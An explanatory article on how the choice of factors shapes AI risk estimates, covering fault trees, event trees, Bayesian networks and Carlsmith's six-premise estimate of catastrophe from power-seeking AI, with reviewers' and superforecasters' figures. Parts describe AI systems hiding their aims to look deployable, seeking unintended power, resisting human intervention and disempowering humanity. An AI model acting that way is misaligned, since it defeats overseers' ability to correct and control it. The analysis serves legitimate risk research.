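# How the choice of factors shapes the conclusions of AI risk models

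## How a risk model turns a list of factors into a probability

A risk model estimates how likely a harmful event is when there are few or no past cases to count. The modeller names the event, lists what would have to happen for it to occur, assigns each item a probability and combines the probabilities by fixed rules into a single figure. Engineers developed the method for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence to estimate, for instance, how likely it is that people will lose control of a powerful AI system or that attackers will use one to shut down a power grid.

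Nuclear safety and AI safety both turned to models because they lacked a record of serious accidents. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States in the mid-1970s, and none had had an accident that released significant radioactivity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) therefore had to estimate the risk rather than measure it, but it could use existing data on how often pumps, pipes and valves fail. For AI, even data on components are mostly missing, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes structured questioning of experts to fill the gap.

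The top event is the event whose probability the modeller wants to estimate. A factor is any event, condition or quantity that has its own probability or value in the model. Decomposition means dividing the hard question of how likely the top event is into smaller questions about factors. Two modellers who decompose the same question differently often reach different figures, and a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the decomposition.

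### The rules for combining probabilities

An invented case will serve to show the arithmetic. A modeller wants the probability that, before the end of 2036, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) causes a blackout of more than a day in a certain large city. The modeller can think of one way for this to happen:

- A: the company that runs the city's grid gives an AI agent direct control of its switches.
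- B: the agent sends a command that cuts off the city.
- C: the company's engineers fail to restore power within a day.

The modeller puts A at 0.5. The other two figures have to be conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. If you draw two cards from a pack without putting the first one back, the chance that the second is an ace is 3 in 51 when the first was an ace, and 4 in 51 when it was not. In the same way, the modeller has to estimate how likely the command in B is if the agent already controls the switches, and how likely C is if the engineers face a blackout that the agent has caused. The modeller puts B at 0.6 and C at 0.5.

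The chain rule then gives the probability that all three happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

which here is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%. The rule holds for any events whatever and for any number of them, so long as each probability takes all the earlier events as given. Only when the events are independent, so that none of them changes the chance of another, may the modeller drop the "givens" and multiply plain probabilities.

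The probability that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Without the subtraction, cases in which both happen would be counted twice. If the events are independent, one can instead multiply together the chances that each one fails to happen and subtract the result from 1. Reliability engineers often just use the plain sum. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues explain in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) that this sum is within about ten per cent of the true value when the individual probabilities are below 0.1, and that it errs on the high side. Published probabilities of AI catastrophe are sometimes much larger than 0.1, and the plain sum can then be far too high. For example, two independent pathways with a probability of 0.4 each have a combined probability of 0.64, but the plain sum gives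 0.8.

In a conjunctive model, catastrophe occurs only if every listed condition holds, while in a disjunctive model any single condition is enough. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that a conjunctive model can never give a probability higher than that of its least likely condition, and a disjunctive model can never give one lower than that of its most likely condition. Real disasters usually mix the two, with several routes to the same outcome and several steps along each route.

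### Four ways to set out the same model

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a top event back to its causes. The analyst writes the top event at the head of the page and works downwards, asking at each level what could have brought the event about, and joins the causes by gates. Under an AND gate the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur; under an OR gate one is enough. Vesely and colleagues add a condition that is easy to overlook. Where one failure changes the chance of the next, the analyst must write the dependence into the definition of the event, as "B given A", and with several inputs each must carry all the preceding ones as givens. An AND gate drawn in this way is the chain rule in pictorial form. The blackout looks like this:

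```
         City blackout of more than a day
                        |
                       AND
        ________________|________________
       |                |                |
  A: company       B: agent sends   C: engineers fail
  hands over       the command,     to restore power,
  the switches     given A          given A and B
      0.5              0.6              0.5
```

An event tree runs the other way, forward from an initiating event. It splits into branches at each point where something may succeed or fail, until every branch ends in an outcome. If the blackout model starts from the handover, it has four outcomes, and their probabilities add up to 1.

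| Company hands over the switches | Agent sends the command | Engineers restore power within a day | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | No blackout | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | – | No blackout | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Short blackout | 0.15 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Blackout of more than a day | 0.15 |

Fault trees and event trees serve different purposes. According to *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984), fault trees "lay out relationships among events", while event trees lay out sequences linked by conditional probabilities.

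Fault trees and event trees both owe their standing to the Reactor Safety Study, though only event trees originated there. The Department of Defense and NASA had developed fault tree methods over the previous decade, and in the summer of 1972 the study's team set out to use them for the whole analysis. The study records that the team soon found fault trees good for estimating how often an engineered system fails but poor at describing accidents in which many safety systems affect one another. So the team borrowed the decision trees that business analysts used for choices under uncertainty. The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, renamed them event trees because a reactor's safety systems are largely automatic and leave few decisions to make. Event trees laid out thousands of possible accidents, and fault trees supplied the probability that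 each safety system would fail in each accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first large-scale application of the two techniques and takes it as a model for work on AI. However, according to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), limited data made the calculations uncertain, and the summary hid this by presenting the very low probabilities too confidently. An outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis nonetheless praised the methodology.

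The third form, the Bayesian network, is a graph of variables in which each variable has a probability table conditional on the variables that point to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl put such networks on a formal footing. For the blackout the graph is short:

Handover → Command → Blackout

The tables for the command and the blackout have two entries each. The probability of the command is 0.6 if the company has handed over the switches and 0 if it has not. The probability of the blackout is 0.5 if the agent has sent the command and 0 if it has not. Multiplying along the arrows gives 15% again. An observer can also use the network to reason backwards from evidence. Suppose that 2036 ends without a long blackout, and the observer does not know whether the company ever handed over its switches. The probability that it did falls from 0.50 to 0.41, because some of the worlds with a handover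 would have had a long blackout. Jackson and colleagues see two advantages in using networks for AI risk. Networks can take in new evidence, and their arrows make the dependence between factors explicit. However, the tables can grow exponentially as the number of arrows increases.

A premise chain needs no diagram. It is a numbered argument in ordinary sentences, each conditional on the ones before:

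1. By the end of 2036 the grid company will give an AI agent control of its switches (0.5).
2. If so, the agent will send a command that cuts off the city (0.6).
3. If both, the engineers will fail to restore power within a day (0.5).

Philosophers and AI researchers like to present a risk model as a chain of premises because a critic can accept one premise and dispute the next. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI has six premises. Touzet and colleagues quote a shorter chain from a proposal to adapt nuclear methods to AI. It multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it.

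Every form gives the blackout a probability of 15%, because the same three judgments go in and the same rule combines them. The forms differ in how easily a modeller notices that something is missing. A fault tree prompts the modeller to ask what else could cause the top event, while a premise chain has no natural place for that question. In the network, the missing causes are easy to overlook because their omission appears only as a zero in one entry, the probability of a long blackout when the company's own agent has not sent the command.

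### What the modeller has to decide

The modeller makes four choices before there is any number to estimate. Jackson and colleagues observe that such structural choices are hard to revisit later, and that there is no consensus on which form of model suits which kind of AI risk.

The modeller first defines the top event and its time horizon. Small changes in wording can greatly change the result, even when the modeller's beliefs about the world stay the same. If the modeller of the blackout also counts short blackouts, the last two rows of the event tree both qualify and the probability doubles to 30%. The Reactor Safety Study put the annual chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 for a single reactor, and 1 in 200 for the 100 reactors that the team expected by 1980. It put the annual chance of an accident at a single reactor that would kill a thousand people or more within a short time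 at 1 in 100 million. All three figures come from one model, and a journalist could quote any of them as "the risk of a nuclear accident". Vesely and colleagues advise choosing a top event that is neither so general that the analysis becomes unmanageable nor so specific that it gives too narrow a view of the system.

A risk model also needs pathways, the separate routes by which the top event can occur. Engineers call the limit of what the analysis covers the system's outer boundary, and Vesely and colleagues give an example of one drawn too tightly. Failures inside the boundary have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and failures outside it about 1 in 10,000. The designers add a backup to everything inside, and the calculated risk drops to 1 in a million. But the failures outside still have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the system is a hundred times more dangerous than calculated. On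 this view, an absurdly small result means only that the system will fail in some way the analyst did not consider. The reactor team conceded that they could not prove they had covered every accident, although they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that mattered much. They could list the parts of their machine, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that the assumption of identifiable failures carries over to AI systems that operate in open-ended environments.

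A modeller must also decide how finely to divide each pathway into steps. For machinery, the practical answer is to stop at the level of components for which failure data exist. A finer division can still change the result substantially, as another of Vesely and colleagues' examples shows. Two amplifiers run side by side, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the system fails only when both do, and they fail independently, its risk of failure is 1 in a million. When an amplifier fails, however, 90% of the time it goes dead and the other carries on. In 5% of cases it short-circuits and takes the whole system down, and the analyst cautiously assumes the same of the remaining 5%. Including these failures raises the risk to 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times higher. The finer division is better here because it reveals a route to failure that the coarser one hid. A question such as "will the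 agent send the command?" has no components with known failure rates, so one modeller may leave it whole and another may divide it into five steps with equal justification.

The last choice is how the factors depend on one another, which the reactor team called the most uncertain area of their study. Earlier estimates for engineered systems had been far too small compared with real experience. The team believed that the same techniques would have given them equally unbelievable figures, so they put a large effort into working out which failures depended on which. In their event trees, a broken pipe followed by five safety functions that each work or fail gives 32 possible sequences on paper. Many of these make no sense. For example, if the first injection of cooling water fails, the core melts whether or not the later recirculation of water works. Removing such cases left 12 sequences. AI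 risk modelers seldom have physics of this sort to help them identify dependencies. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume that their parameters are independent, and that the assumption is rarely justified. Justifying it would mean considering ten pairs of parameters in a model with five, and forty-five pairs in a model with ten.

### Why the division should make no difference

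Call a judge coherent if all of the judge's probabilities obey the rules above. For such a judge, the way in which someone divides the question has no effect on the answer. This follows from the rules themselves. If B consists of two parts, B1 and B2, then the chain rule requires that

P(B given A) = P(B1 given A) × P(B2 given A and B1)

and the modeller can put either side into the calculation with the same result. Likewise the probability of the top event is the probability that it comes about by the first pathway plus the probability that it comes about in some other way. Drawing the second pathway on a separate branch adds nothing that a coherent judge had not already counted. So if the top event stays the same and the answer moves when someone redraws the model, there is a mistake somewhere. Either a version of the model left out a pathway, or somebody misjudged a probability, or the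 model has the dependencies wrong.

The first problem is a misjudged probability. The blackout stands at 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%. A second modeller thinks the middle step (B) is too coarse and splits it in two: the agent comes to treat cutting off the city as a way of doing its task (B1), and then no automatic safeguard blocks the command (B2). The modeller gives each part 0.7, which sounds like a cautious answer, slightly better than even. Together the parts come to 0.49, and the total drops to 0.5 × 0.49 × 0.5, or about 12%, even though neither the world nor the evidence has changed. Somebody who believes 0.6 for the whole step and 0.7 for its first part is committed to about 0.86 for the second part, because 0.7 × 0.86 is 0.6. The three judgments are therefore inconsistent, and at least one is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Perhaps the modeller thought properly about safeguards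 for the first time when splitting the step, and 0.49 is the better figure. Perhaps 0.7 is just the number people give when they feel fairly sure of something. An agent might also send the command by mistake, without ever having treated the blackout as useful. In that case B1 was never necessary for B, and the split has left out a pathway.

Leaving out a pathway entirely shifts the estimate in the same direction. Suppose a third modeller keeps the original three steps but also considers that attackers might use their own AI agent to break into the grid from outside, and judges that this adds 5 percentage points. The total is then 20%. (If the modeller meant that such an attack has a 5% chance in all, independently of the first pathway, the overlap would be subtracted and the total would be a little over 19%.) The 15% was calculated correctly, but it covered only blackouts caused through the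 company's own agent, and the mistake was to read it as the total probability of the blackout.

A wrong dependency can cause a larger error than either. Suppose the engineers fail to restore power within a day in one out of five ordinary emergencies. A modeller who uses this figure for the last step gets 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6%. The figure is accurate, but it comes from emergencies caused by storms and broken transformers. The chain rule requires the probability of failure when the cause is an agent that controls the switches, which the original modeller put at 0.5.

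These errors can also cancel out. Splitting the middle step and adding the attackers gives a total of a little over 17%, close to the first model's 15%. Two models may therefore agree by luck, because one has too low a probability for a step and the other leaves out a pathway.

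## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known premise chain about AI risk. Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the subject, divides the scenario of humanity losing control to AI systems by 2070 into six premises. He gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it and multiplies them to get about 5%. He calls the figures unstable and subjective, and he offered them mainly to help people find out where they disagree. They have served that purpose well, because a dozen reviewers and a panel of experienced forecasters later gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

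The top event is an existential catastrophe before 2070 caused by AI systems seeking power nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith takes the term "existential catastrophe" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens.

### Which AI systems count

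The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems. Such a system has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
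- Strategic awareness: its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their environment.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has agentic planning because it works out the consequences of possible moves. It lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A thermostat has neither. A language model that writes a business plan on request also lacks agentic planning, unless it uses plans to choose its own actions.

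Carlsmith deliberately set the bar for capability low enough to include some systems that might pose little threat even in large numbers. He also measured capability against the world of 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a questionnaire that the researcher Ben Garfinkel filled in, explains that Carlsmith chose this baseline to leave room for a future in which APS systems exist but gain little power because everyone has strengthened their defences. A low bar makes the first premise more likely and the later ones less likely, because more of the systems that clear it are harmless.

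### The six premises

| By 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
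| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his 65% for premise 1, a forecast of AI progress, partly on his colleagues' research. A model by Ajeya Cotra, for example, gave more than a 65% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070. He also cites expert forecasts from 2017 that varied greatly with the wording of the question. The median expert gave more than a 30% chance that by 2066 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 10% chance or less of the "full automation of labor" by the same year.

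Carlsmith gives premise 2 an 80% probability because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. The other 20% covers worlds in which they are not, perhaps because collections of specialised systems can do those tasks without planning strategically as a whole.

Premise 3 compares two kinds of system, and Carlsmith found it hard to judge. He thinks it would be very difficult to build an APS system that never sought unintended power in any physically possible situation. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. The dangerous system must also look attractive to deploy. It could look attractive by hiding its aims, although that takes a particular pattern of incentives, and people will be watching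 for it. Or a company might deploy a system it knows to be risky because the system is profitable and competitors are doing the same. He settled on a probability of 40%.

Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 65% probability. If premises 2 and 3 hold, many developers, some of them careless, could build tempting but misaligned systems, and he doubts that governments would coordinate well enough to restrain them all. On the other side, he notes that earlier, smaller failures might already have prompted a response, that the systems might be limited, and that everyone has a strong interest in avoiding trillion-dollar mistakes. He gives premise 5 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control, though a world that had allowed that much damage would be in bad shape. He admits that he gave premise 6 little thought, and he put it at 95%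 because a permanent and unintended loss of power seemed very likely to ruin the value of the future.

The product of the six probabilities is 5.1%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes of the same kind that do not fit every premise. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

### What "strong incentives" means

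Premise 2, to which Carlsmith assigns 80%, concerns systems with all three APS properties. It is conditional on such systems being feasible, and it requires more than someone trying to build them. Some critics have misread the figure as the chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, and have thought it absurdly low. On Carlsmith's definitions, agentic AI already existed when he wrote, because he counted AlphaGo and other game-playing programs as agentic planners.

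Carlsmith also uses the word "incentives" in an unusually broad sense, which makes the premise easier to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood. Carlsmith then says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fireproof one. In the same way, developers may have incentives to build APS systems even if nobody wants strategic awareness for its own sake. Strategic awareness may come with the most efficient training methods, or arise on its own in any sufficiently sophisticated system.

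The premise sets no threshold for a "strong" incentive, and the reviewers' probability estimates for it ranged from 20% to 90%. It also isn't strictly necessary for the catastrophe, since, as Carlsmith points out, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity.

### What the horizon, the threshold and the exclusions do

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. His main arguments do not depend on that date, and he notes that a later one would raise the total. Assuming that sufficiently advanced systems exist would also raise it. If premise 1 is treated as certain and the other estimates are unchanged, the product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 8%. If premise 2 is also treated as certain, it is about 10%.

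These two figures are calculated from the 2021 inputs and are not Carlsmith's own estimates. Someone who learned that APS systems had arrived early would probably also change the probabilities of the later premises. In defending his 40% for premise 3, for example, Carlsmith says that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and an early arrival would remove most of that time. Even certainty about the first two premises raises the product only to 9.9%, so Carlsmith's 2022 revision to above 10% must come at least partly from changes to the later premises or from catastrophes outside the chain.

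The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4, by contrast, doesn't change the top event. Almost any route to the disempowerment of humanity would cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, so a coherent judge would reach the same total with or without the extra step. Carlsmith's figures for premises 4 and 5 multiply to a 26% chance of disempowerment, given the first three premises. If he had set the threshold at ten trillion, premise 4 would have become less likely and premise 5 more likely, and the 26% should have stayed the same. The step does help the forecaster consider whether people would recover from a disaster that was terrible but not final. But it also requires the forecaster to multiply two uncertain numbers instead of estimating one, and the modeller of the blackout lost three percentage points by splitting a step this way.

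Other writers have divided the same argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets it out in four steps: some AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of those have misaligned goals, some of those seek power, and humanity is disempowered as a result. It has no separate step for incentives or for an intermediate level of damage.

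Carlsmith's exclusions lower the figure more directly, by narrowing the top event. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which a misaligned system does fatal harm without seeking power. He concentrates on power-seeking because he considers other failures easier to contain. A system that does not try to gain or keep power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people step in. But the excluded catastrophes may still add to the total risk. The forecaster Eli Lifland, one of the reviewers, put the probability of Carlsmith's top event at 30% and that of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%. Carlsmith's 5% also covers only one kind of catastrophe, so quoting it as "the risk from AI" misrepresents it.

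The premises also omit some routes to the top event. A developer might accidentally release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy, and systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound and adds a percentage point or two to allow for such cases.

The top event is not clearly defined. Garfinkel thought the idea of permanent disempowerment needed more clarification than anything else in the argument. As a test, he offered Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by computer emulations of human minds. Carlsmith replied that whether humans have been disempowered in such a world depends partly on whether the emulations count as human and partly on how the change came about. If people had consented to the trades that led to it, although most would not have wanted the result on reflection,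 he would call it an edge case. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different answers to premise 5.

### Carlsmith's own tests

Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even without these deliberate changes, his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had most in mind. The ranges are wide largely because the six probabilities are multiplied together. If all six premises had the same probability, 46% each would give a total of 1%, 61% would give 5%, and 86% would give 40%. Errors on separate premises may cancel out, but they compound if they all lean the same way.

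Carlsmith also rewrote the argument in an appendix, with fewer premises and more hopeful wording, partly to address the worry that a long chain of premises pushes the estimate down. But he did not think the solution was to stop dividing questions. In a reply to a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he noted that an undivided claim can hide how many separate things must all be true for it to hold.

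The shorter version has three premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would (35%).
3. Deployed systems of the dangerous kind disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The second figure is 35% rather than 40% because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying. The product is 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. It should be at least the 5.1% from the six premises, because any catastrophe that satisfies all six also satisfies these three, and the three cover some further catastrophes that happen without strong incentives. His two sets of numbers are therefore slightly inconsistent, though Carlsmith himself says that small differences are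 lost in the noise.

The hopeful versions of the six premises begin with "it won't be possible and financially feasible to build APS AI systems" and continue in the same manner. Their probabilities are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, which are the original figures subtracted from 100. Each can be read as the chance that a premise fails if all the earlier ones hold. Multiplying each by the chance that the earlier premises hold gives 35, 13, 31.2, 7.3, 8.1 and 0.3 percentage points. These add up to about 95%, as they must, because the chance that all six original premises hold is about 5%. About two thirds of the total comes from APS systems not being feasible by 2070 and from alignment not being so hard.

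The agreement among these versions is weak evidence that the 5% is sound. Carlsmith produced all the numbers, knew the first answer when he wrote the others, and tried to keep them consistent. If he had underrated the difficulty of alignment in the original, he would have carried the same mistake into every rewording. He says much the same, and adds that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A stronger test would be to give each version to different people who had not seen the others.

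### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to read the draft and assign their own rough probabilities. Carlsmith's collection of the results, *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, eventually covered twelve reviewers. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half gave 2% or less and half gave 3.5% or more, so Carlsmith's 5% was a little above the median.

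Ten of them gave definite figures for at least five of the six premises. The table gives their answers and Carlsmith's in per cent. The last row gives the median answers of a panel of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, who assessed the same premises in a later project.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall figure given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
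| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 1.7 (five premises) | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
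| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

Two reviewers are missing from the table. An anonymous computer scientist skipped premise 3, gave mostly upper or lower bounds for the rest, and put the total risk below 0.001%. Nate Soares merged the later premises and gave the highest total. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low.

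Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070 but trillion-dollar failures almost certain if the earlier premises held, while the engineer thought the systems very likely and the failures improbable. The choice of horizon can therefore matter a great deal. If premise 1 is set to certainty, Wallace's other answers give a 17% chance of disempowerment, about twice the 8% that Carlsmith's answers give on the same assumption. This again is arithmetic, and Wallace might have changed the other answers too. Still, a reviewer whose estimate for 2070 is lower than Carlsmith's may be more worried than Carlsmith about what happens when the systems arrive.

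Thorstad's total is so much lower than the others mainly because of two answers, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. In the review, Thorstad also raised a doubt about instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith argues for but does not list as a separate premise. This is the claim that agents with very different objectives would have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes the claim in a form strong enough to support the argument. Garfinkel also found it the least convincing part of Carlsmith's case. A separate premise would have made this disagreement easy to see. Without one, readers have to look for it in the written comments that accompany the estimates.

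Most reviewers' overall estimates are the product of their answers, but the product did not always match their intuitions. Garfinkel had expected something closer to a couple of per cent, was surprised to get 0.4%, and wondered whether the number of steps had lowered the result. Carlsmith sympathized with this suspicion. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65%, partly because of distrust of long chains of premises for the same reason.

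Rohin Shah, who was not among the twelve, also estimated probabilities for the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Shah got 3% and later thought 4% would be closer. This is better evidence than Carlsmith's own rewordings because it comes from another person. But Shah used the same six premises, so both results leave out any pathway that the premises don't cover.

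### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, provided the superforecasters and ran the project under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023), the forecasters first worked alone. They then saw one another's forecasts on a shared platform, where they could argue and revise, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's final answers.

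The superforecasters' median probabilities for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But their medians for premises 4 to 6 multiply to only 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They differed most from Carlsmith on whether a trillion dollars of damage would end in the disempowerment of humanity. He put the chance at 40%, and they put it at 5%.

The product of the six medians is about 0.2%, but the panel's own figure for all the premises being true was 1%, five times as high. Multiplying medians can produce such a gap even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters estimate two premises. One answers 20% and 90%, another 90% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. Some of the panel's gap may arise this way, and some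 may arise because people think differently about a whole question than about its parts. The group medians are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

Premise 6 explains part of the difference between the superforecasters' estimate and Carlsmith's. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. Using his figure for this premise would raise their overall estimate from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a matter of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Multiplying the probabilities of only the first five premises gives the probability that humans lose power, whether or not that would be a catastrophe.

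The same panel also forecast a different top event. Its median forecasts were 40% for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if AGI had arrived by then, 6% for an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these medians imply 2.4%, more than double the panel's 1% for the six premises. The later deadline allows more time for a catastrophe, and any route to it counts. The definition of the technology also matters, since the panel thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Carlsmith notes that these two forecasts are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

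The exercise moved Carlsmith only somewhat towards the lower numbers. The written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does.

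## Whether long chains of required steps push estimates too low

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo both suspected that the number of premises had lowered their totals. The suspicion already had a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on catastrophic risk from AI, calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and ends up with a small number that makes the outcome look very unlikely. Yudkowsky's post on the subject, from March 2016, makes three separate charges against this procedure:

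- People estimate the later stages without really supposing that the earlier ones have happened.
- People avoid probabilities close to 1, so every added stage lowers the product.
- Some of the stages that people list as required are optional.

A given chain may be guilty of one of these and innocent of the others.

### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. The article listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

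By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages and had two left, collecting enough delegates and winning the party convention. At 50% each, his chance should have been 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, gave him 74%. Yudkowsky infers that the two probabilities must have been something like 90% and 80%. He thinks Silver imagined the spring of 2016 using his beliefs from August 2015, when he saw Trump as a weak candidate, even though a Trump who had passed four stages would have been much stronger.

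In early January, Silver's estimate of Trump's chances was still only 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016) in *Fortune*. Trump won the nomination, and Silver published a long post-mortem in May. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as writing that "we made a big mistake" because the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. The neuroscientist and election forecaster Sam Wang agreed. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, says that clear signs had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond the data. Another of Wang's posts, *Did data journalism lose*, says it was possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016.

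The case is weaker evidence against long chains than it looks. It is a single event, and things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Wang repeats a figure of 10–12% from the post-mortem's discussion of what the initial estimate should have been. Six stages with a probability of 70% each give 12%, so on this view a six-stage chain would have worked with better numbers. Many commentators also dismissed Trump in 2015 without listing any stages. The market's 74% is also not quite the number that Silver should have given in August for the last two stages. By March the traders had seen how Trump passed the first four, by what margins and against which rivals, whereas Silver in August would have had to average over every way that could happen.

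### Judging later stages as if the earlier ones had not happened

Errors in conditioning can be very large. If a jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and you have no idea which, the chance that ten beans drawn from it are all blue is 1 in 3. The first bean has a 1 in 3 chance of being blue, and if it is, the other nine must be blue too. Someone who uses 1 in 3 for every draw raises 1/3 to the tenth power and gets about 1 in 59,000.

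Anyone who thinks about the jar for a moment will get it right, but Yudkowsky claims that people who know the rule still fail to follow it when the subject is complicated, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than the surprise itself would. His second example is an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, of the chance that cryonics works. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman listed many things that could go wrong and gave each a probability. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

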